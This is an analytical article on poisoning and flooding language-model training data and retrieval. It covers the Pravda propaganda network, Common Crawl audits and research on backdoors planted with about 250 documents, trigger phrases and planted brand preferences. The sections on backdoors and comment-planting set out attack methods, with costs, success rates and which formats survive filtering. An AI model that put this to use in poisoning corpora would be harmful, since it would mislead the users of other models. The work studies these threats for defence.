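Bara then kept the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos. The simple formula's intervals were right 40.0% of the time when all the estimates came from one memo, and 92.7% of the time when each came from a different memo. In the second case, the two formulas did equally well. Large numbers of reports therefore do no harm when they come from separate original sources.

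The direction of these results is unsurprising because Bara used dependent data in a formula that assumes independence. The experiment shows how large the mistake can become with a language model's actual errors, but it doesn't show that chatbots combine their sources this way.

Less predictably, the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its errors in repeated readings. Once Bara corrected for this as well, the intervals were right between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. He chose this correction after seeing the simpler one fall short, though he estimated it from separate data. Putting the same document to the same model twenty times therefore gives much less information than twenty independent readings would.

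Bara also tested whether a program could detect the reports' common source by comparing their texts. The program sorted the four reports in each set into clusters by similarity. Some sets came from one memo and some from four, and Bara varied the wording of the explanations separately. Changing the wording altered the number of clusters by 1.425 on average, while going from one memo to four altered it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero.

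This test was deliberately harsh because the explanations came from fixed templates without details from the particular memo. Real articles often reveal a common origin through a shared quotation or mistake, but a flooder can remove those traces too. For retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses sets of six differently worded passages that all support the same wrong answer.

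### How far the analogy holds

A training corpus has no list of its contributors. When 200 planted passages lowered the prediction that the bridge was "safe" from 0.9 to 0.3, it made no difference whether they came from 200 sites or from one. In training, the flooder gains from the amount of text and doesn't need false identities, but they help in other ways. If a developer blocks one domain, the others remain, and a search system that avoids showing several pages from one site may still show several from one owner. A person who checks the citations may also mistake five domains for five independent sources.

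Certification alone would therefore not protect a corpus. A developer who knew the owner of every page would still have to give less weight to pages with the same owner.

Training also differs from a vote, which has one winner, because it leaves some probability for each competing claim. Something like Condorcet's reasoning still applies, as Krestnikov (2026) found in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch. Each math problem in the training text appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give half the probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among all the possible wrong ones.

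When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When they all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8% of the time. The slight shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were shorter. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. A coordinated falsehood is the same everywhere, so a model has less basis for favoring the truth over it than over mistakes people make separately, which are spread over many wrong answers.

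The evidence for this is still thin. In the main experiment, the preference for correct solutions appeared only in the largest of four model sizes. The contrast between random and consistent errors also held in separate tests with models of up to three billion weights. However, models did favor the correct solution over one consistent false rule of a different design. Krestnikov makes no claim about the far larger models that companies sell.

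On the retrieval route, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) tested whether models count sources. They gave 13 models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person or thing, each with a named source. The models generally preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against two identical tables from two different social media users, and all 13 models switched to the social media version. The average shift in probability was about 34 points.

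The other two versions of the test show that the models responded mainly to repeated text, and that the number of sources made little difference. When both users' names stood above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models stayed with the government. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points, almost as large as with two users. Relying on repetition is worse than counting votes in one respect, because a flooder would not have to invent a second source.

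Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it. In one small model, extra training combined with such an instruction reduced it by up to 79%. All 13 models tested were older ones with openly available weights, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Current chatbots may do better, and in a real search the copies would seldom be identical.

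Deduplication is another difference from peer-to-peer networks, where a fake participant can behave exactly like a real one. Because deduplication removes copies, a flooder needs new wording as well as new names. But it lets paraphrases through, and it may discard one of two similar articles by reporters who inspected the bridge separately.

The size of a flood also has to be measured differently, as a share of the text about one question. Many peer-to-peer systems work as long as dishonest participants stay below a certain fraction of the whole, and a Sybil attack pushes them above it. No flood comes close to such a fraction of the web. The Pravda network's estimated output for a year is less than 0.2% of the pages in one monthly Common Crawl archive. But a few dozen pages may be most of the text that exists about an obscure bridge, and even there the flooder may not need a majority. If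 a tenth of the relevant text is planted, a model that reproduced frequencies would output the false claim in about one answer in ten. Its other answers might also include a statement that sources disagree, which may be all the flooder wants.

Douceur's result is therefore a poor guide to how far a flood will change a particular model's answers. Bara's theorem applies better here, because it covers anyone who has only the reports. A developer or reader needs information from outside the pages' text to tell whether fifty pages provide more evidence than one, such as who owns the sites or which inspection the articles rely on.

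Douceur's warning about unacknowledged authorities also applies here. Developers who trained models on web text did not check whether pages were independent, but they had some protection as long as a new article about an obscure bridge took somebody an hour to write. That labor limited the number of false sources, much as the allocation of internet addresses limited the number of false computers, but a language model can now write the article in seconds.

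## How pages that nobody reads can influence a model

A printed newspaper without readers influences nobody. A website without readers can still influence people through a language model, provided that four premises hold:

1. Crawlers collect pages without regard to how many people read them.
2. Some of the pages they collect survive the developer's filters.
3. The model learns from whatever survives.
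4. People read what the model writes.

Common Crawl satisfies the first premise because it chooses what to fetch by counting links, not visits. Readers still help indirectly when they link to a page or copy its text elsewhere, which gives a crawler more chances to find the text. The second premise is true of some pages from almost any large site. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, about 4% of documents remained after filtering and deduplication, and no step measured readership. The third premise follows from how pretraining works, and the fourth is true of popular chatbots.

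The premises establish only that a page nobody reads can have some influence on a model. The size of that influence depends on how many such pages get through the filters and how much other text on the same subject is in the training data. Similar reasoning applies to retrieval, but the page must also rank well for a particular query.

### The history and size of the Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign digital interference, found the Pravda network in 2023 through pravda-fr.com, a site aimed at France. Its first report on the network, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes 193 related sites. Five "pravda" sites for Western countries shared a server address in Russia. A common icon and neighboring addresses connected them to 41 sites that the operators had created in 2022 for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. The remaining 147 sites covered places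 in Russia and Ukraine, and the oldest dated from 2013. These sites had mostly reported sports, festivals and official events, but the network turned to the war after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The sites took their articles from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and machine-translated them. One translation called Catherine Colonna, a French foreign minister, "The Column". In the summer of 2023, the five "pravda" sites published 152,464 articles in under three months. That November, each site received between 10,700 and 55,000 visits. If they were still publishing at the summer's pace, that was about three visits per article.

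The newer sites had even fewer readers. The American Sunlight Project found that the site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours in January 2025. The site received 955 visits a month, lasting 29 seconds on average, so at that rate it published more than 50 articles per visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its 12 working accounts on X had between 18 and 57 followers each and all followed one another.

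Almost nobody reads these sites, though some of the older ones have drawn more of an audience. The page of crimea-news.com on VK, a Russian social network, had more than 16,000 followers.

The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), published two days after the agency's first report, traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had run news sites since at least 2013 and had worked for an enterprise under Crimea's Russian-controlled government. VIGINUM suspects that TigerWeb runs the network for a client but could not identify one.

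The network kept growing after it was exposed. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that it had expanded considerably within weeks. Later counts vary with what researchers include. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives NewsGuard's figure of 150 sites, while DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) reports several hundred.

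### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

For an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab researchers searched Common Crawl, a web archive, for pages from several propaganda operations. They then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, could recite the text.

In the second step, the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original. A long match is strong evidence of memorization, because most sentences can continue in many ways. Even if a model that had never seen the article gave each correct next word a probability of one half, it would get 50 words in a row right only about once in a quadrillion attempts ($0.5^{50} \approx 10^{-15}$). The test needs a base model, because post-training teaches a chatbot to reply to an opening sentence instead of continuing it.

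| Material | What Common Crawl held | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda pages | 37 by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | No meaningful test possible |
| RT article on "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's RRN site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Empty shells | Not reproduced |
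| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | One almost word for word |

The Pravda sites are easy to crawl. Their robots.txt file points to a sitemap, so a crawler doesn't have to find each article through links. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software also began to rate the network's domain, news-pravda.com, more highly in November 2024. The domain's age may explain part of the increase, because the network had moved its sites there only that year.

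Forty thousand pages is still a small number, since the American site alone would publish that many in 23 days at the rate the American Sunlight Project measured. If the pages survived at the average rate for Olmo 3, about 1,500 would remain before the selection for quality. More might survive because they are in English, or fewer because so many are copies. Even 1,500 could matter on a narrow subject, and in one experiment 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

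The audit could not test whether any model had learned Pravda text. Llama's training data end in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. Olmo 3 would have been little better, since its web text stops at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had only begun to collect many pages from the domain. An investigator would need a base model trained on crawls from 2025 or later.

DFRLab states that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' responses, but the evidence shows only that the pages are in the archive. The prediction is plausible for subjects on which little else has been written, particularly in languages with less text.

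### What the other tests add

The RT article repeated a popular Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama's near-perfect continuation shows that an article from a state propaganda outlet can pass Meta's filters and that the model can memorize it almost word for word. But RT has a large audience, and other sites copy its articles. The result supports the premises about filtering and learning, but it doesn't show that pages nobody reads would also pass the filters and be learned.

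Reciting an article also differs from endorsing it. A chatbot built on the same weights might complete the article when given its first sentence but still call the story false when a user asks about the laboratories.

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation known for passing off invented stories as the work of real Western news outlets. DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce text from the operation's RRN site, and correctly concluded that pages in Common Crawl do not always end up in a model's training data. But this test does not prove that Meta discarded the pages. Models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. A page that appeared once could have shifted Llama's weights slightly without Llama being able to reproduce it. A model can also learn a claim from many differently worded articles without being able to complete any of them.

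Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish Chinese state media under other names. Many of these sites use scripts to load articles after the page opens, so Common Crawl stored the pages without the article text. The firms probably chose this design for ordinary reasons, not to keep their propaganda out of the archive.

The press releases on the same domains are part of the raw HTML, and Common Crawl stored them in full. Llama could reproduce most of a 2023 release in which China's state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq War. The model also supplied the phone numbers and web addresses of public relations firms when given their names. Few people read such announcements, so this is the audit's best evidence that a model can learn from obscure text. However, the distribution service PR Newswire also carried the CGTN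 release, so Llama may have learned it from there rather than from Glassbridge's pages.

These are individual cases, and DFRLab gives no success rate for a random sample of articles, so the audit shows that memorization happens but not how often. A Pravda article that appears once on a single subdomain may be more like the RRN pages than like an RT article with 17 captures.

### Whether a lack of readers reveals the aim

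The American Sunlight Project reasoned that the network was probably meant for machines because it had so few readers and made so little effort to win more. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) went further in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, writing that NewsGuard had "confirmed" that the network sets out to affect chatbots. They relied on an audit in which chatbots repeated the network's claims, but the network could have had that effect without intending to.

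Low readership is evidence of a machine audience only if it is more likely in a network aimed at machines than in one with another purpose. Plenty of websites meant for people have no readers either. Suppose that an analyst initially puts the chance of a machine audience at 25%. She thinks that a network aimed at machines would have almost no readers in 90% of cases, and that any other cheap propaganda network would have almost none in 60%. After seeing the visitor numbers, she should put the chance at

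$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.6} \approx 0.33$

The figures are invented, but any analyst who expects cheap propaganda to fail with readers will learn little from its failure.

The network's history also weakens the argument from timing. The American Sunlight Project dated the network to February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. According to VIGINUM, only the German site's domain dates from that month, and the site published nothing until June. Its design is very similar to that of the sites for Ukrainian towns, which the operators began to create in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The operators may simply have reused an old template, including its faults, for new countries.

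The network may have been built to reach people through search engines, and VIGINUM notes that search promotion is one of TigerWeb's main services. When investigators searched for general terms such as "France Ukraine", pravda-fr.com was not among the first results, but it came first on Google for "leader palestine syndicate", a narrow query about current events. A strategy of publishing on everything to appear in rare searches would explain both the volume of articles and the small number of visits to each. It would also put the pages where a chatbot's search might find them, whether or not anyone planned it. The sitemap fits this explanation just as well, because search engines use sitemaps too.

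Sanctions restrict RT and Sputnik, but copies of their articles at other addresses get around the restrictions. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish firm CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and crimea-news.com was the most common destination. The links show that the sites can be used to get around the restrictions, but editors who took the sites for ordinary local news could have added many of them. On X, 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, also cited the network, mostly to debunk its claims.

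Once the software exists, another site costs almost nothing, so the operators can add one without expecting much from it. On one day in November 2018, they registered 30 sites within a few minutes. The American Sunlight Project found that the Basque-language site carried nothing specific to Basque communities. The operators do make some decisions, though. They choose different Telegram channels for different countries, and they launched a site about Syria shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

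Contractors may publish pages to impress a client, since they can present millions of articles as an achievement even if nobody reads them. The evidence for this motive comes from Doppelgänger. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) draws on hacked correspondence from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that coordinated the operation for Russia's Presidential Administration. In a folder meant for the Administration, the firm's staff collected reposts of a false story about a yacht belonging to Ukraine's president, and articles debunking it. Even a debunking could apparently count as proof of impact. Nobody has published similar files from TigerWeb. An Al Jazeera article mentions a related theory, that the Pravda network exists to make Western observers think Russia is influential.

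These motives can coexist and change over time. Operators who began by targeting search engines could have started targeting language models later, perhaps after reading Western reports that said they were already doing so.

### Statements and documents about intent

John Mark Dougan made the best-known statement of intent when he told Russian officials at a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI* also quotes him calling AI "a tool to be leveraged".

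Dougan is not known to run the Pravda network. Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025) connects him with CopyCop, another Russian operation, which launched more than 200 fake news sites in 2025. Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop's material regularly attracts genuine engagement on social media. If Dougan's remarks describe CopyCop's aims, an operation can seek to influence AI and also have human readers, so readership is an even less reliable sign of intent.

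In *Taming the Machines*, Andreyeva argues that Russia has no globally competitive model of its own, so it can influence the leading chatbots only through their data. This explains why the Kremlin might want such a network, but it is not evidence that TigerWeb's client ordered one.

Internal documents are stronger evidence, though they too concern a different operation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, dated May 2023 to April 2026. They include plans to influence search engines and chatbots through Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. A planning document on Germany, dated 15 January, puts the number of pages already created at 200,000. It sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms.

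The document doesn't name the German sites, so outsiders cannot use it to check the figure. The planners may have used "train" to mean publishing pages for chatbots to find through search. They probably didn't mean pretraining, because new text takes months to reach a model's weights and an outsider cannot control when that happens. Still, the files show that a Kremlin contractor had made influencing AI a goal by early 2026.

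The known connection between this contractor's operation and the Pravda network is slight. From October 2023, VIGINUM observed 304 automated X accounts linked to Doppelgänger sharing six articles from Pravda sites. The accounts may have belonged to a joint campaign, or their operators may simply have found the articles useful. Either way, the accounts were showing Pravda articles to people on X.

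## How much planted text it takes to change a trained model

Whether the roughly 1,500 Pravda pages that might survive filtering are enough to change a model depends on the kind of change. A few hundred documents can teach a model to react to a code word. Changing what it says about a widely covered subject seems to take far more, and the change may not last through post-training.

Researchers have mostly studied two questions separately: how much text an outsider can get into a training corpus, and how a given amount of planted text affects a model trained on it. Headline writers covering "poisoned" models often apply a number from one question to the other.

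### Early work on both questions

For years, research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. The researchers bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none.

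Their second case, Wikipedia, matters more for language models. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a false edit that is live when Wikipedia takes the snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. The figure was higher for most of the other languages they examined, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

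*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.5% of Wikipedia would be up to 0.27% of the training data for the first OLMo models, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of that data. In the collection behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, so the same 6.5% would be about 0.004%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the second counts documents, but Wikipedia's share clearly varies a great deal between corpora.

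Zhang and colleagues then pretrained models with 604 million to seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted, and post-trained them as chatbots. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to favor one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or to get a factual comparison wrong. After post-training, one of the models answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

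Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor lasted even when only 0.001% of the data was planted, but the researchers tested no other attack below 0.1%. That is a lot of text for changing a belief. Out of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons if divided equally, all of it in made-up conversations where a user asked for that exact comparison.

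### A backdoor from 250 documents

Planting a fixed percentage of the training text becomes unrealistic as corpora grow, since 0.1% of six trillion tokens is six billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore fixed the number of planted documents. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 into the pretraining text of each model, using models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion weights. The amount of ordinary text grew with the model, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest.

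Each of these documents began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. None of the documents made a claim. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and produced gibberish afterwards. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

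The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Reading more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest.

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data when they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

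### Why a belief is harder to plant than a trigger

The experiment did not test whether 250 pages can change a model's opinions. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviors.

The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted text, so gibberish followed it every time, no matter how much other text the corpus contained.

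A claim that a common vaccine is dangerous has competition. Suppose that one passage in every million tokens of ordinary text calls the vaccine safe, and that someone plants 250 passages calling it dangerous:

| Size of corpus | Passages calling the vaccine safe | Planted share of passages about the vaccine | Planted share of passages with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12,000 | 2.0% | 100% |
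| 260 billion tokens | 260,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 6 trillion tokens | 6 million | 0.004% | 100% |

The frequencies are invented, and a real model does more than count passages. But they show why a constant number of documents could be enough to plant a backdoor and still have a negligible effect on a belief.

The gibberish test also involves a simpler behavior, since the model only has to write nonsense after one particular string. A planted belief has to come up when people ask about the subject in words the planter never used, and it has to persist despite related facts the model has learned elsewhere.

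*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested beliefs more directly by giving an already trained model with eight billion weights further training on documents asserting 40 false facts. The belief rate was 8% with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but rose only to 32% with 500. Planting the same facts in pretraining would probably have been harder, because the documents would have been scattered among billions of ordinary pages.

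The contrast is weaker for obscure subjects, where 250 planted pages may face as little competing text as the trigger documents did. The model would still have to apply the planted claim to differently worded questions. Souly and colleagues' result may be a reasonable guide to such cases, though they did not test any.

### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues at New York University reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that a small amount of planted text about vaccines affected a model's output, even though vaccines are about as widely discussed as any subject. They generated false medical articles with a language model and mixed them into the Pile, a well-known training corpus. According to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's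 output increased by 4.8%. The million tokens amounted to 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

Tangermann's headline calls the whole model compromised, which is much too strong. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that used to write 100 harmful passages would now write about 105. A change this small is roughly what one would expect when planted text competes with a lot of other text. The measure also covered harmful content in general, so any of the many false claims in 2,000 articles could contribute to it. It doesn't show that the model learned a particular claim, let alone that it reproduces one consistently.

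More worryingly, the standard tests for medical models did not pick out the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the university's medical center. Those tests mostly cover medicine in general, so a model can do well on them even if its answers about vaccines are slightly worse. In a simulation, a program that compared the models' output with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

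### The chance that a planted comment gets in

Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the corpus at all, and that the exact number of documents matters less. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of getting text in through comments on other people's web pages. They took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the published filters for Olmo 3's data, without posting anything on real sites.

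| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The text extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | 28.8% |
| Language filters keep the page | 40.4% |
| Quality filters keep the page | 47.1% |

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. The last three steps multiply to 5.5%, so the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl is

$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$

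or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, a difference too small to matter here. To end up with 250 documents, the attacker would need

$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$

attempts. Most of them fail at once because the page has no comments. Of 190,000 pages, about 6,500 would have a comment section, the extractor would keep the planted text on about 4,600, and the filters would leave about 250. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, since the page around each comment was different.

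The true number of attempts is probably higher. By Graf and colleagues' count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could post only on those pages, planting 250 documents would take about 820,000 attempts. The estimate also leaves out moderators who delete spam and the chance that the crawler doesn't return to the page after the comment appears, since Common Crawl collects only a sample of the web each month. The number could be lower if another developer's filters were more lenient than the ones in this test.

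The 0.13% that Graf and colleagues report is the success rate of a single attempt. It would equal a share of the archive only if the attacker tried every one of the archive's billions of pages. Their comparison of this figure with Wikipedia, which makes up half that percentage of the documents in Olmo 3's collection, can therefore mislead.

Advertisements, which anyone can buy on other people's pages, failed almost completely as a way to get text into the corpus. Among more than a million advertising slots on stored Common Crawl pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders that a script fills when a visitor opens the page, and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, three-quarters of the slots held a separate frame from another site, whose contents do not become part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text, but in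 the cases the researchers inspected, it was either topic links that Google generates automatically or stray code. The researchers left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as part of the page.

### What planted preferences did to a model

Graf and colleagues measured the effect on a model using three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favored the first company. They planted 40 of these in the training text and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model assigned to an answer favoring the first company with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference. They trained a separate model for each pair and averaged the results over the three.

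After pretraining, the researchers applied instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations. It contained no planted text. These are the scores for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights:

| Planted share of training tokens | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% (+11.2 points) | 53.6% (+2.3) |
| 0.01% | 71.2% (+18.7) | 54.6% (+3.3) |
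| 0.1% | 71.5% (+19.0) | 54.0% (+2.6) |

Planted text making up 0.01% of the tokens shifted the base model's preference by 18.7 points, and ten times as much text shifted it hardly any further. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining two or three points may be partly chance, because the test had only 60 questions across the three pairs and the largest amount of planted text did not leave the largest effect.

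The planted texts in this table looked like transcripts of a chat with an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tested the highest dose with plainer question-and-answer labels and with no labels. All three versions worked about equally well in the base model. After tuning, the question-and-answer version still shifted the score by 2.2 points. The unlabeled version, which most resembles a flooder's articles, had no apparent effect after tuning, with the model scoring 0.3 points below the clean one.

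The doses were also far larger than 250 documents. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.01% dose is 5.2 million tokens, or about 100,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. If one attempt in 750 succeeds, planting that many would take about 77 million attempts, and even the smallest dose would take almost eight million. The figure of 190,000 attempts applies to Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, not to making a model prefer Boeing.

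The results for smaller models complicate the explanation based on competing text. All the models received about 40 tokens per weight, so a larger model read more ordinary text and, at the same percentage, more planted text. One can therefore compare models that read similar amounts of planted text:

| Model | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
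| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million weights | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

The larger model was trained on eleven times as much ordinary text, but this did not weaken the effect. For these preferences too, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the training data, at least before instruction tuning.

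Perhaps this is because ordinary web pages seldom say that Citroen is better than Renault for rural driving, while the planted texts and the test questions all made such comparisons. The planted texts would then have had little direct competition, even though many people write about cars. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, a bigger corpus may not protect a model through size alone.

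### What survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They had GPT-4o-mini write Wikipedia-style paraphrases of at least 250 pages for each of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks.

| Planted text | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|
| A claim that one thing is better than another | 65.3% |
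| A harmful answer to a request | 70.0% |
| The trigger phrase attached to that request | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing changes a passage's wording but keeps its meaning. The backdoors depend on exact strings, which the rewriting model mostly dropped as noise. False claims in fluent prose usually remained because they were part of the passage's meaning.

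Rewriting pages reverses which attack is harder. The gibberish backdoor takes very little text to plant, but rewriting removes nearly all of it. False claims about brands took much more text and faded in instruction tuning, but they survived rewriting two times in three. Rewriting therefore helps a good deal against backdoors but does little against flooding. It may even help the flooder slightly, because it leaves the false claim better written. Graf and colleagues suggest other measures, including treating comments separately from the rest of the page.

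### Whether larger models would resist

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models. At the highest dose, the model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift in preference, and the one with 1.3 billion kept about 14%. If this trend continued, tuning would leave almost none of that shift in a commercial model. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab tested for memorized propaganda, has more than 300 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment.

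The trend is too inconsistent for such a long extrapolation. At the highest dose, the remaining shift fell from 7.4 points in the smallest model to 0.9 in the second largest, then rose to 2.6 in the largest. At the lowest dose, the closest to what a real campaign might achieve, it varied between 1.5 and 4.2 points with no clear direction.

Other experiments do not show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs lasted through post-training in models of up to seven billion weights, with no clear relation to size. They used less planted text per comparison than Graf and colleagues did at their highest dose, so the difference may come from the post-training, for which the two teams used different conversations. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor, which survived clean post-training and was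 stronger in larger models, up to four billion weights.

Commercial models may do better than these small ones because their post-training is much more extensive than two passes through a set of example conversations, and some of it rewards accurate answers. They have also learned more facts, so a false claim is more likely to conflict with one of them. But these advantages are smaller for obscure subjects, which post-training seldom covers.

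Before instruction tuning, the highest dose produced a shift of 19 to 21 points in every model, so the larger models had learned the preference as well as the smaller ones. Tuning may have erased the preference, or it may have taught the models to compare products more evenly when they answer as an assistant, while the association stayed in the weights. In the second case, the preference could return under an unusual prompt or after further training. Even-handed comparison would also do little against a false statement about when a bridge opened, because that question doesn't call for weighing two sides.

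Researchers invented all of these planted texts for experiments, unlike the Chinese state media articles that others have used in pretraining. No one has published such a test on a model of commercial size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers run one by including harmless backdoors at several rates in a large training run and checking what remains at the end. To learn about flooding, a developer would have to do the same with harmless false claims, some about famous subjects and some about subjects that hardly anyone has written about.

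## State-controlled media in training corpora

Chinese newspapers regularly print articles scripted by the central government, and crawlers collect many of these from the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this text through six studies, from an open training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. They call it state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or selects. They accept that no single study is decisive, so it matters which step between state media and chatbot answers each one supports.

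### State text in an open corpus

For the first study, researchers compared the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus made from Common Crawl data, with two collections. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had identified as government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

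To find shared text, they counted the five-word sequences in each document. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists of counts for two documents, their similarity is

$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$

This is 0 if the documents have no sequence in common and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers treated 0.2 or more as a match. For two documents of equal length without internal repetition, that means a fifth of the sequences are the same. Two assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that in 86% and 95% of the pairs, respectively, one document was copied from the other or both drew on a common source.

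Over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched. Among documents that mention certain leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Among those about soccer and the weather, it was close to the average.

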